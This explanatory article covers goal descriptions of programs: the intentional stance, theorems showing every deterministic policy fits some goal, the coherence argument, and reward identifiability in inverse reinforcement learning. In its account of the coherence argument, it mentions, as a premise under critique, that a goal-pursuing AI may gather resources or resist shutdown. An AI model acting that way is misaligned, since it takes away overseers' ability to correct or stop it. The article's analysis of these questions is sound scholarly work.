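# When a Program Can Be Described as Pursuing a Goal, and Whether That Description Is Unique

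## Describing a program by what it is trying to achieve

People often explain what a program does by naming a goal. For example, they say that a chess program gave up its knight because it was trying to win, or that a thermostat switched on the boiler to keep the room warm. Such an explanation is called a goal description. It explains a program's behaviour as the pursuit of some goal, given stated beliefs about its surroundings and a stated level of competence. Goal descriptions are short, and people can use them to predict behaviour in new cases. Someone who knows only that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen in a position nobody has played before.

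Describing a program by its goal raises two problems. It might be possible to describe anything, even a stone, as pursuing a goal, in which case the description would tell us little. And several goals might fit the same program equally well, so that its behaviour would not determine what it is trying to do. Stating either problem exactly requires some terms, most of which one small example can introduce.

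### A mouse that usually finds the cheese

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse at the centre of a small grid. A block of cheese lies to the mouse's left or right with equal probability. The mouse sees which side it is on and moves towards it with probability 0.8. A short program could replace the mouse, taking the side of the cheese as input and returning the direction of movement as output.

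A program's policy is the rule that links its inputs to its actions. In general, it gives the program's action, or the probability of each action, for every history of inputs. Watching the mouse ten times therefore provides only a sample of its behaviour, since the policy also covers situations that never came up. The environment is whatever receives the actions and returns the inputs, here the grid with its cheese.

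A utility function represents a goal by assigning a number to each outcome, or to each whole history, which ranks them for the agent. MacDermott and colleagues give the mouse +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A mouse that always got the cheese would score 1, and one that moved at random would score 0.

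Most programs act more than once, and for them the standard framework is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is given the current state and action, a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of interaction, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The agent's aim is to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

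r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose the grid is longer, and the mouse can reach a cheese worth 1 on its third move or a crumb worth 0.85 on its first. With γ = 0.9, the cheese counts for 0.81, so the crumb is the better choice. With γ = 0.95, the cheese counts for about 0.90 and becomes the better choice. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the mouse can only smell the direction of the cheese and does not know its own position on the grid, the process is "partially observable", and the mouse must act on its beliefs about the state.

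The mouse-program can be described without mentioning goals. In a mechanistic description, it reads the sensor, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and goes to the side of the signal if the number is below 0.8 and to the other side otherwise. In a goal description, it wants the cheese, knows where the cheese is, and makes a mistake one time in five. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, stress that these are two explanations of the same behaviour of the same system. They are not competing hypotheses, and they do not divide systems into two types.

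Describing a program this small by its goal adds nothing, because its three lines of code predict everything it does. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy gave mostly practical reasons for talking about a program's beliefs and goals even when its complete listing is available. The listing determines the program's behaviour, but an observer often cannot see the program's current state. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations yields a general statement about what the program will do. Ascribing beliefs can also help with repairs. If a shared computer refuses to run a user's job, an engineer can ask whether the system believes that the user's quota has run out, and can often test this with little understanding of the internals.

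There is also a less practical reason to describe behavior by its goal. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that no single chemical explanation covers all of these movements and no others, so the goal captures something they have in common that the physiology misses. This reason doesn't apply to the 0.8 mouse, which has one sensor and one rule, because the rule covers exactly the cases that the goal covers.

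### Stances and thermostats

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) introduced the usual terms for this discussion by describing three ways an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the opponent uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, the opponent ignores the physics and assumes that each part does its job, just as anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores the design as well and treats the machine as a rational agent. The opponent works out what information and goals the machine has, then predicts the move that would best serve those goals.

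Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and then to the intentional stance, makes prediction faster but adds an assumption each time. The physical stance works in principle for everything but is hopeless in practice for a chess computer. The design stance fails when something breaks. The intentional stance fails then too, and also when the design is merely poor, because it assumes that the machine finds the best move. However, it drastically narrows the moves to consider. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a typical chess position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering.

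Dennett also saw how easily the intentional stance could be applied. He suggested that the lectern in his lecture room could be said to believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to desire above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett answered that it adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to match. This is a trivial goal description, one that fits only because it restates the behaviour and so predicts nothing further.

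The thermostat is a harder case than the lectern because it responds to its surroundings. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He granted that nobody needs this description to understand a thermostat, and admitted that he was being somewhat provocative. But he held that the ascription was legitimate and had one modest use, because the same beliefs and goal describe thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms.

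In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, John Searle (1980) wrote that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that attributes beliefs to "the hunk of metal on the wall" is false. He presented this as an assertion and gave no argument for it. He did explain that people find it natural to attribute human states to tools, metaphorically, because tools extend human purposes. His more serious objection was that the distinction between the mental and the non-mental has to be intrinsic to the system. If it depended on the observer, anyone could count hurricanes as minds and people as mindless.

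Dennett accepted only part of that picture. Anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact. He found only differences of degree between the thermostat and a person, with no point at which real belief begins. His more relevant point here is that the control mechanism that regulates temperature when connected to a boiler will regulate the water level when connected to a water tank, or speed when connected to a train. Nothing inside the device makes its state mean "too cold" rather than "too low" or "too slow". If it also had eyes, ears and some knowledge of geography, there would be fewer other systems in which it would still work.

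Scholars still disagree about whether simple feedback devices are agents. McGregor and colleagues list Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their artificial-intelligence textbook, among those who count such devices as agents, and the philosophers Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas among those who do not. They propose studying "as-if" agency, the conditions under which a system behaves as though it were an agent, and leaving open whether a true agent needs something more.

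### What a goal description reports

Two views of what makes a goal description true underlie the thermostat example. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Dennett and Donald Davidson are its best-known defenders, and David Lewis held a related position. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say roughly that to explain behaviour well, an explanation must be sufficiently simpler than the alternatives and predict accurately enough across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Ascribing to an apple a desire to reach the ground fails this test, because it is no simpler than citing gravity and predicts worse. Ascribing to a person a desire for coffee passes, because it is far simpler than describing the cell biology of buying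 a cup and loses little accuracy.

On the rival view, a goal is an internal state that causes the behaviour. Dennett wrote that, for a realist, asking whether someone holds a particular belief is like asking whether they have a particular virus. Observers can guess from the symptoms, but the answer depends on what is inside the person. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find the same assumption in research that trains classifiers on a neural network's internal activations to detect goals. Searle shared this view only in part, because he required inner causes but held that running a program could never supply them. On his account, no search of a program's internals would find a real goal.

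Two mice can have identical policies but choose their moves differently. One looks up a direction for each input in a table, while the other computes where each move would lead, compares the results and picks the better move. An interpretationist has little reason to treat them differently, except that the table may be so simple a mechanism that describing it in terms of goals adds nothing. Someone who takes goals to be inner causes will want to say that only the second mouse has one.

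The views also disagree about what to conclude when two goal descriptions fit a program's behaviour equally well. Someone who believes that goals are inner states concludes that the observer is missing a fact and should look inside the program. Dennett allowed that two rival interpretations might be about equally good, and better than any third, with no further fact to settle which is right. He thought that an intelligent creature's beliefs probably do correspond to structures in its brain, but he insisted that this is a separate hypothesis, and that the pattern in behaviour would be real even if the hypothesis were false.

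### Two questions and three unknowns

A goal description has three components. The first is the goal, written as a utility function U or as a reward function with a discount factor. The second is a world model M, the agent's explicit or implied picture of how its environment responds to actions. The third is a behavioural model c, an assumption about how the agent turns its goal into actions, for example perfectly or with random errors. Together they give a predicted policy, or a set of policies if several are equally good. The description fits a program if the program's actual policy is one of those predicted.

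The *existence* question is whether any combination of U, M and c fits a given policy. McGregor and colleagues prove that one always does, since every program fits some goal, possibly a trivial one. The question is therefore informative only if we restrict which descriptions count. A goal can also fit merely because it excludes no behavior. When Rajcic and Søgaard remove the cheese from the grid, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so aimless wandering fits the goal perfectly.

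The question of *uniqueness* is whether two descriptions that both fit can differ in a way that matters. Replacing U with aU + b, where a is positive, makes no difference to how policies rank. For example, if the mouse's utilities are 10 for cheese and 0 for none, instead of +1 and −1 (a = 5, b = 5), its expected utility rises from 0.6 to 8, but what it has reason to do stays the same. Rescaling can still matter under a behavioural model in which errors become rarer as the stakes rise. Doubling the mouse's utilities while leaving the rest of that model alone would raise its predicted success from 0.8 to about 0.94, so the observer would have to adjust the assumed competence to get the same policy back.

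Other differences clearly matter. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse's goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The three goals produce the same movements in the little grid, but they would produce different ones if someone replaced the cheese with another piece or with bread.

McCarthy doubted that any system of practical interest would admit radically different and equally good ascriptions of belief. He compared the problem to solving a cryptogram, since a very short one may have two solutions but a longer one almost never does. A mouse with one binary choice is like a very short cryptogram, so more than one description may fit it. Dennett took up the comparison and called the danger of such ties practically negligible for human beings. Both were stating expectations about rich systems judged by demanding standards. The formal setting of McGregor and colleagues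 demands only that the behaviour be optimal, so a single policy can fit many combinations of goal and belief, and these "can be of very different character".

An observer may know none of the three components. Dennett noted in 1971 that any prediction from the intentional stance depends on the goals, information and rationality that the predictor assumes, and that beliefs and desires can each be ascribed only in light of the other. Several combinations of the three can therefore produce the figure of 0.8, and each row below gives one that fits the mouse.

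| Goal | Beliefs | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Get the cheese | Correct | Slips one time in five |
| Get the cheese | Wrong about the side one time in five | Perfect |
| Avoid the cheese | Cheese always lies opposite to where it appears | Slips one time in five |
| Reach either wall, no matter which | Correct | Perfect |

The last row fits only in the weak sense, because it would also fit any other probability. The mouse's movements are consistent with the third row, even though it sounds perverse.

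In practice, researchers fix some of the unknowns by assumption. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a policy or from observed behaviour, generally assumes that the environment is known. McGregor and colleagues let goal and beliefs vary together and, for most of their results, assume perfect competence. MacDermott and colleagues start from a stated utility function and allow any level of competence. The choice of assumption affects what an observer concludes. An observer who assumes that the mouse acts perfectly must rule out the first row of the table, and will conclude that the mouse has bad eyesight or does not care about cheese.

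## Why every program fits some goal

An observer who can freely choose which goal and beliefs to attribute to a program can choose ones that just copy what the program does. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a formal version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They begin by defining a program's behaviour without referring to anything inside the program.

### Behaviour as a transducer

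A transducer consists of a probability distribution over the next output and a rule that gives a new transducer for the remaining steps, depending on which output occurs and which input comes with it. This definition refers to itself and has no base case, but a method called coinduction makes it rigorous. McGregor and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to a more familiar definition, which gives a probability distribution over sequences of outputs for every sequence of inputs, with no output depending on inputs that arrive later.

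A transducer gives its first output before it receives any input, so the transducer for the mouse in the cheese grid starts by outputting "wait" with probability 1. If the input is then "cheese on the left", it turns into a transducer that outputs "left" with probability 0.8 and "right" with probability 0.2. If the cheese is on the right, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that looks up its moves in a table and a mouse that plans them are the same transducer if they make the same moves with the same probabilities after the same inputs.

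### A world with a hidden success signal

A policy is a transducer that takes inputs and outputs actions. A teleo-environment does the reverse, taking the program's actions and returning the program's inputs. On each step it also emits either "success" or "nothing", a signal the program never receives. The program's supposed goal is to maximize the probability that success occurs at least once, so further successes add no value. The signal "nothing" means only that success did not occur on that step.

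The success probability of a policy π in a teleo-environment ε is therefore a sum over steps:

S(π, ε) = P(first success on step 0) + P(first success on step 1) + …

A policy π is optimal for ε if S(π′, ε) ≤ S(π, ε) for every other policy π′. If ε places the cheese at random and emits success when the mouse reaches it, the mouse has a success probability of 0.8. A mouse that always went to the cheese would have a success probability of 1, so the first mouse's policy is not optimal for this teleo-environment.

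A teleo-environment expresses a goal and a set of beliefs in one object. It is the world the program would have to believe in for its behaviour to be the best way to succeed, and it need not resemble the place where the program actually runs. The observer in this framework knows the whole policy, so more data would not settle which goal is right.

### From existence to specification

It is very easy to find a teleo-environment for which a given policy is optimal. In what McGregor and colleagues call the "doom" environment, success never occurs, whatever the program does. Every policy has a success probability of 0, so none beats any other and all are optimal. The 0.8 mouse, Dennett's lectern and a random number generator all behave like perfectly rational agents who believe they cannot succeed.

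The doom environment fits every policy because all policies do equally well in it, so it seems reasonable to ask for a stricter condition. A teleo-environment *specifies* a policy if that policy is the only optimal one, so the goal and beliefs together determine the behaviour. The specification theorem states that some teleo-environment specifies a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it never randomises.

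The 0.8 mouse shows why randomising rules out specification. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two other mice, one that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.9 and one that does so with probability 0.7. From the outside, this arrangement is indistinguishable from the 0.8 mouse, so in any teleo-environment the 0.8 mouse's success probability is the average of the other two. At least one of those two mice must then do at least as well as the 0.8 mouse, so the 0.8 mouse is not the only optimal policy. The same argument covers any policy that randomises after some history, because one can create two alternatives by raising and lowering the probabilities after that history and leaving the rest of the policy unchanged.

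For the other half of the theorem, we can build a teleo-environment around any deterministic policy π. As long as the program does exactly what π would do, the environment returns a uniformly random input on each step and emits success with probability 3/4. If the program ever departs from π, the environment turns into the doom environment.

A program that follows π goes k steps without success with probability (1/4)ᵏ. This approaches zero as k grows, so the program is certain to succeed eventually. Now suppose there are two possible inputs, and another program departs from π only after one particular sequence of two inputs, which occurs with probability 1/4. The probability that this program has still not succeeded when doom sets in is (1/4)³, or 1/64. Its overall probability of success is therefore 1 − (1/4 × 1/64), or 1 − 1/256. A later or rarer departure reduces the probability of success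 by less, but every departure reduces it, so π is the only optimal policy.

Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4. If success were certain at some point, all later actions would be equally good, and the optimal policy would not be unique. The inputs are random for a similar reason, because if an input never arrived, all responses to it would be equally good.

This teleo-environment describes an agent that believes it can succeed only by doing exactly what it does. The goal description is trivial because writing it down requires writing down π, and anyone using it to predict the next action has to look the action up in π.

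McGregor and colleagues call the theorem, in a sense, a "no-go theorem", because it implies that agents' behaviour has no special feature that an observer could test for. Every deterministic policy, however pointless it looks, is the unique best way to pursue some goal. Requiring the supposed beliefs to stay consistent as inputs come in does not rule out any of these policies, because every optimal policy allows an attribution that updates by a variant of Bayes' rule called value-laden filtering.

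The theorem depends on comparing a program with all possible policies. McGregor and colleagues show this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a known puzzle in decision theory. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to leave at the second one, but has no memory and so cannot count them. The driver can only continue with some fixed probability p at every exit, and so succeeds with probability p(1 − p). The best choice is p = 1/2, which succeeds a quarter of the time. (For the fifth exit, the best p would be 0.8.) A driver with a memory could do better by counting exits, but among policies without memory, a random policy can be uniquely optimal.

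### Utility over whole histories

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had earlier reached much the same conclusion using utility functions instead of success signals. For a deterministic policy, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. A program that follows the policy gets 1 on every step, the maximum possible, so it maximises U. With a discount factor of 0.9, its total is 10, while a program that departs from the policy on the first step gets at most 9. This penalty is milder than doom, but it also makes departing from the policy worse than following it.

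Shah's examples included a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action beginning with the letter A. Neither seems to pursue a goal, yet each maximises a utility function of this kind. The construction works because U can depend on the whole history in any way. A policy that randomises also maximises such a function, but only one that gives the same expected utility to every action the policy might take, so the function cannot explain why the mouse's figure is 0.8 rather than 0.6.

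### The coherence argument and its critics

Shah was answering an argument that advanced AI systems will pursue goals, which people in AI safety call the coherence argument. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky. In steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent whose preferences break certain rules is liable to accept a sure loss, meaning that it ends up worse off by its own standards than it had to be.
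2. A sufficiently advanced agent will not accept sure losses.
3. Its preferences will therefore obey the rules.
4. An agent whose preferences obey the rules maximises expected utility, for some utility function.
5. An agent that maximises expected utility pursues goals, and may gather resources or resist shutdown in order to achieve them.

The rules are usually the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which concern preferences between lotteries, or gambles over outcomes. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity forbids circular preferences. Independence requires that the preference between two lotteries stays the same when a third is mixed into both with the same probability. Continuity, roughly, forbids treating one outcome as infinitely more important than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an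 agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The usual example of a sure loss is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up back at the start with $150 less.

Shah objects to inferring that a system pursues goals from the fact that it maximises expected utility. If every policy maximises some utility function, then learning that an AI system maximises expected utility rules out no behaviour, not even twitching. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the logical point that an agent with any history of behaviour might be coherent, because it might rate that history above all others.

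The traveller could likewise reply that they enjoy going round in circles, as Richard Ngo (2019) noted in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*. The trip counts as a mistake only if the traveller cares about world-states (how things stand at a given moment) and not about trajectories (how things unfold from beginning to end). No coherence theorem requires an agent to care only about states, and people often care about trajectories too. For example, someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and there may be no snapshot of the world that contains enough information to tell whether this has happened.

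Even if utility depends only on world-states, the traveller's behaviour need not be incoherent. Ngo pointed out that nobody returns to quite the same state. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburnt, and with new memories, and the axioms allow someone to care a great deal about such details. An observer can show that the traveller is incoherent only by first deciding which differences between states matter. Ngo later lost confidence in the exact definitions used in this argument but still broadly agreed with it.

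The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the argument's first step, the claim about sure losses. The "coherence theorems" that people often cite for this claim do not establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains no claim about losses. The link between breaking an axiom and losing money has to come from separate arguments, called money pumps, which describe a series of trades that would leave an agent who broke an axiom with a sure loss. These arguments rest on assumptions that one can reject.

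Thornley's main example concerns completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still has none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. The agent has a gap in its preferences rather than being indifferent, because a dollar would sway an indifferent agent. An agent with such a gap might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. It can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades on offer, following this rule never requires it to act against a preference. It therefore avoids sure losses even though no utility function represents its preferences.

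Thornley concludes that some agents are not expected utility maximisers, and Shah concludes that all of them are. These conclusions are compatible because Thornley was discussing preferences and Shah was discussing behaviour. The owner of the egg maximises a trivial utility function over histories, whatever trades they make.

Defenders of the coherence argument reply that these strange utility functions are irrelevant, because developers train AI systems by grading the outcomes they bring about, and such training would eliminate a system that went round in circles wasting energy. This seems right for systems trained in that way. But it adds a premise, that the system will care mostly about outcomes, and the conclusion then depends mostly on that premise rather than on the axioms. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also defends a link between coherence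 and goal-directed behaviour, though her title refers only to a force towards such behaviour, which is compatible with exceptions.

### Ruling out trivial goals

The specification theorem guarantees at least one trivial teleo-environment for each deterministic policy, but much less trivial ones may specify the same policy. A deterministic chess program that played perfectly would be optimal both for winning and for doing exactly what it does, and optimality gives no basis for preferring either description. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank the descriptions that fit, whereas Dennett held that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others.

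One remedy is to restrict the goals allowed. If an observer lets the mouse's utility depend only on the cheese, and assumes perfect sight and choice, the 0.8 mouse fits only if it is indifferent to the cheese. Finding a mouse that fits a desire for cheese would therefore be informative. But the mathematics cannot supply the restriction. This is why Ngo preferred to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and to speak instead of "goal-directedness", which is openly subjective.

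Another is to reward simplicity. Ronny Fernandez, in *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, agreed that Shah's argument was technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Fernandez cares whether maximising expected utility is the best explanation of a system's behaviour, not merely a possible one. The trivial description is a poor explanation because it contains a full copy of the policy. It does just as badly if the observer requires it to improve predictions. A trivial goal built from the first hundred moves of a chess program doesn't help predict the next move, while the goal of winning does.

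The observer can also look inside the program, which the teleo-environment framework deliberately avoids. Attributing a belief to a program under this framework does not imply that the program reasons about that belief. McGregor and colleagues give the example of someone who believes that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. The framework cannot distinguish these beliefs because both describe the same state of the jar, although the difference might show up in a person's delays and errors. The researchers suspect that the way to rank descriptions will come from bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power, but say they have only begun to work on it.

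## Different rewards that produce the same behaviour

Trivial goals always exist because an observer can choose a program's goal and beliefs together. An observer has much less freedom when they already know how the environment responds to actions and how the agent turns rewards into actions, because only the reward function is then unknown. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of finding that function. A unique answer is more likely in this setting than in any other, but many reward functions still fit the same policy.

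### The rewards that fit a policy

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016) restate their test in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*: a policy is optimal for a given reward if departing from it for a single step would not increase the expected discounted reward in any state.

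Suppose an agent in a world with two states, L and R, and two actions, stay and switch, always goes to R and stays there. Suppose also that its reward depends only on the state in which a step ends, and is either r(L) or r(R). If the agent departs from this policy for one step, that step ends in L instead of R, and its reward is lower by r(R) − r(L). The next step ends in R either way. The policy is therefore optimal whenever r(R) is at least as large as r(L), for example when r(L) = 0 and r(R) = 1, or when r(L) = −3 and r(R) = 50.

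A reward of zero everywhere also passes the test for every policy in every environment, because all policies then earn the same total, as in the doom environment. Ng and Russell called this problem "degeneracy" and suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That excludes zero, but the agent's own reward may not have this property. Shah's construction also applies here. An observer can make a policy optimal by rewarding only the actions it takes, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

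### Scaling, shaping and redistribution

Three kinds of change to a reward function account for much of the ambiguity. Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ as follows:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) to the first step's reward and, after discounting, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) to the second's. When the rewards are summed, the γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the later terms over the whole run, leaving only −Φ(s₀). That amount depends only on the starting state, so shaping can't change which policy is best.

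When an action has several possible results, redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for individual results but keeps their average the same. Suppose a jump from L lands in R half the time and falls back to L otherwise. Rewards of 1 for landing in R and 0 for falling back average 0.5, and so do rewards of −9 and 10, so an agent has the same reason to jump in both cases. Redistribution also allows any reward for a step that can never happen.

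Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to the reward leave the policy the same for three models of behaviour. An optimal agent takes only the best actions and, in their version, takes every tied best action with nonzero probability. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often. Its probability of taking an action is proportional to exp(βA), where A is the action's value minus that of the best action, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. A maximum-causal-entropy agent has a similar formula, but it maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. It accounts for its own future randomness when it values an action, whereas the Boltzmann-rational agent values actions as if it would act optimally from the next step on.

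| Agent | Does scaling leave the policy unchanged? | Does shaping? | Does redistribution? | Do other changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, many |
| Boltzmann-rational, β known | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum-causal-entropy, β known | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An observer learns the least from the optimal agent because its behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. Its policy is the same whether a bad action is slightly worse than the best one or a thousand times worse. With the other two agents, the frequency of mistakes shows the size of the gap. It also shows the scale of the reward, but only to an observer who knows β, as with the mouse whose utilities were doubled.

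Under all three models, an agent with a reward of zero would take every action some of the time. An observer who sees an agent always choose R can therefore exclude the zero reward, but could not do so under Ng and Russell's looser definition of optimality. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that without the rule about ties, an optimal agent's policy does not even determine which other policies are optimal for its reward.

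Observing a policy cannot rule out shaping, because a policy contains fewer independent numbers than a reward. With n states and k actions, a reward that depends on the state and action consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. Cao and colleagues prove that for a maximum-causal-entropy agent and any assignment of values to the states, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy. The agent chooses actions based on the sum of the immediate reward and the value of the next state, so its policy does not reveal the two separately.

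### One policy and two rewards

In the world of L and R, suppose the agent's reward is 1 for each step that ends in R and 0 for any other step, with γ = 0.5. Shaping this reward with Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = 4 gives the rewards in the right-hand column.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| L to L | 0 | 0 |
| L to R | 1 | 3 |
| R to R | 1 | −1 |
| R to L | 0 | −4 |

Under the original reward, staying in R for ever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent in R that leaves for one step and then returns gets 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. An agent in L gets 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 by switching at once and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 by waiting a step. In both states, the better action is worth 1 more than the other.

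Under the shaped reward, staying in R forever is worth −2, and leaving for one step and then returning is worth −4 + 0.5 × 2 = −3. From L, switching at once is worth 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2, and waiting one step before switching is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. In both states, the better action is the same as before, and its value is again higher by 1. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 or a maximum-causal-entropy agent would therefore choose it 73% of the time under either reward.

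The two rewards give very different accounts of what the agent wants. Under the original reward, the agent likes being in R. Under the shaped reward, it likes arriving in R but dislikes being there, and stays only because leaving is worse. Observing the agent at γ = 0.5 cannot show which account is right.

If both sets of numbers stay the same but the agent cares more about the future, with γ = 0.9, staying in R is still best under the original reward and is worth 10. Under the shaped reward, staying in R for ever is worth −10, whereas leaving gives −4 once and remaining in L gives 0, so the best plan is now to go to L and stay there. Even a quick visit to R is worse than staying in L, because it gives 3 on arrival and −4 a step later, which totals 3 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6.

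The change in the discount factor needed to reverse the agent's preference depends on Φ(R). At a new discount factor γ′, the shaped reward ranks policies exactly as if the agent received 1 − (γ′ − 0.5) × Φ(R) for each step ending in R. With Φ(R) = 4, this amount is zero at γ′ = 0.75 and negative above it. With Φ(R) = 200, moving from 0.5 to 0.51 is enough to reverse the preference. Behaviour at γ = 0.5 is consistent with any value of Φ(R), so any change in the discount factor, however small, could reverse the preference.

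Skalse and Abate prove that if the observed agent is Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy, all rewards that fit its policy rank every policy in the same order, as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. The ambiguity is then harmless. If the discount factor changes even slightly, some of these rewards lead to the wrong policy, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. The same is true of any change in the environment's dynamics (the probabilities of moving from state to state). The rewards that fit can then be up to 1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how differently two rewards rank policies.

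The proof for changed dynamics uses redistribution. If someone repairs the floor so that the jump from L always lands in R, the reward that gave 1 for landing there and the one that gave −9 no longer agree. A smaller repair, which raises the chance of landing from 0.5 to 0.51, needs more extreme rewards to produce a disagreement. A reward of −25 for landing in R and 26 for falling back averages 0.5 before the repair and −0.01 after it. These are worst cases, and an observer with good reason to think that rewards are moderate could discount them. They also disappear if the reward can depend only on the state and action, not on the result. But shaping alone can then make rewards that agreed before the change disagree after it, because the average potential of the next state changes with the dynamics.

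### Watching agents in several environments

The two-state example also suggests that an observer could tell the two rewards apart by watching an agent with the same reward at both discount factors, since the rewards predict different behaviour at γ = 0.9. Suppose the original reward is the true one and the agent is a maximum-causal-entropy agent with β = 1. Its steps end in R 73% of the time at both discount factors. The shaped reward predicts 73% at γ = 0.5 but 35% at γ = 0.9. Only potentials with Φ(L) = Φ(R) give the right figure in both cases, and shaping with equal potentials adds the same constant to every reward, which never affects behaviour.

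Cao and colleagues generalise this argument. Two agents with the same reward, but with different discount factors or different dynamics, determine the reward up to a constant if the two settings differ enough. The theorem assumes that:

- both agents are maximum-causal-entropy agents, and the observer knows how strongly they favour randomness;
- the observer knows both policies in full, the dynamics and the discount factors;
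- the reward depends only on the state and the action.

How far the observer can narrow down Φ depends heavily on the assumption about randomness. If the agent in the example always acted optimally, the observer would see it stay in R at both discount factors. With Φ(L) = 0, this would rule out only values of Φ(R) above 2.5.

A goal description can also fail when two agents are observed. Some reward always fits a single maximum-causal-entropy agent, but there may be no reward that fits both. In that case, the agents do not share a reward, or one of the other assumptions is wrong.

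Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to calculate whether two settings differ enough to identify the reward. They combine the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two settings into one matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of linearly independent columns. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is one less than twice the number of states. This condition held for all 100 random pairs of environments they tried, each with 18 states and 5 actions. In a grid of 100 squares, changing how often noise decided the agent's move was enough to meet the condition, and so was changing only the discount factor.

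However, some worlds never meet the condition. If part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, the reward cannot be identified from any number of agents. For example, a bonus for every rainy day would not affect anyone's decisions, so we cannot tell from their decisions whether the bonus exists. It would start to matter only if the agent gained some control over the weather.

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in one new environment may not need to identify the reward exactly. Rolland and colleagues show that if watching an agent in the new environment would not rule out any more of the rewards that fit the behaviour seen so far, then each of those rewards gives an optimal policy there. They tested this in a grid where a random wind pushes the agent. Watching four experts, each in a different pattern of wind, was not enough to identify the reward, but the reward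 recovered from them still produced the right policy under a new pattern. They found the same in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies by chance. When they also assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, remaining capital and new investment, they could identify the weights exactly.

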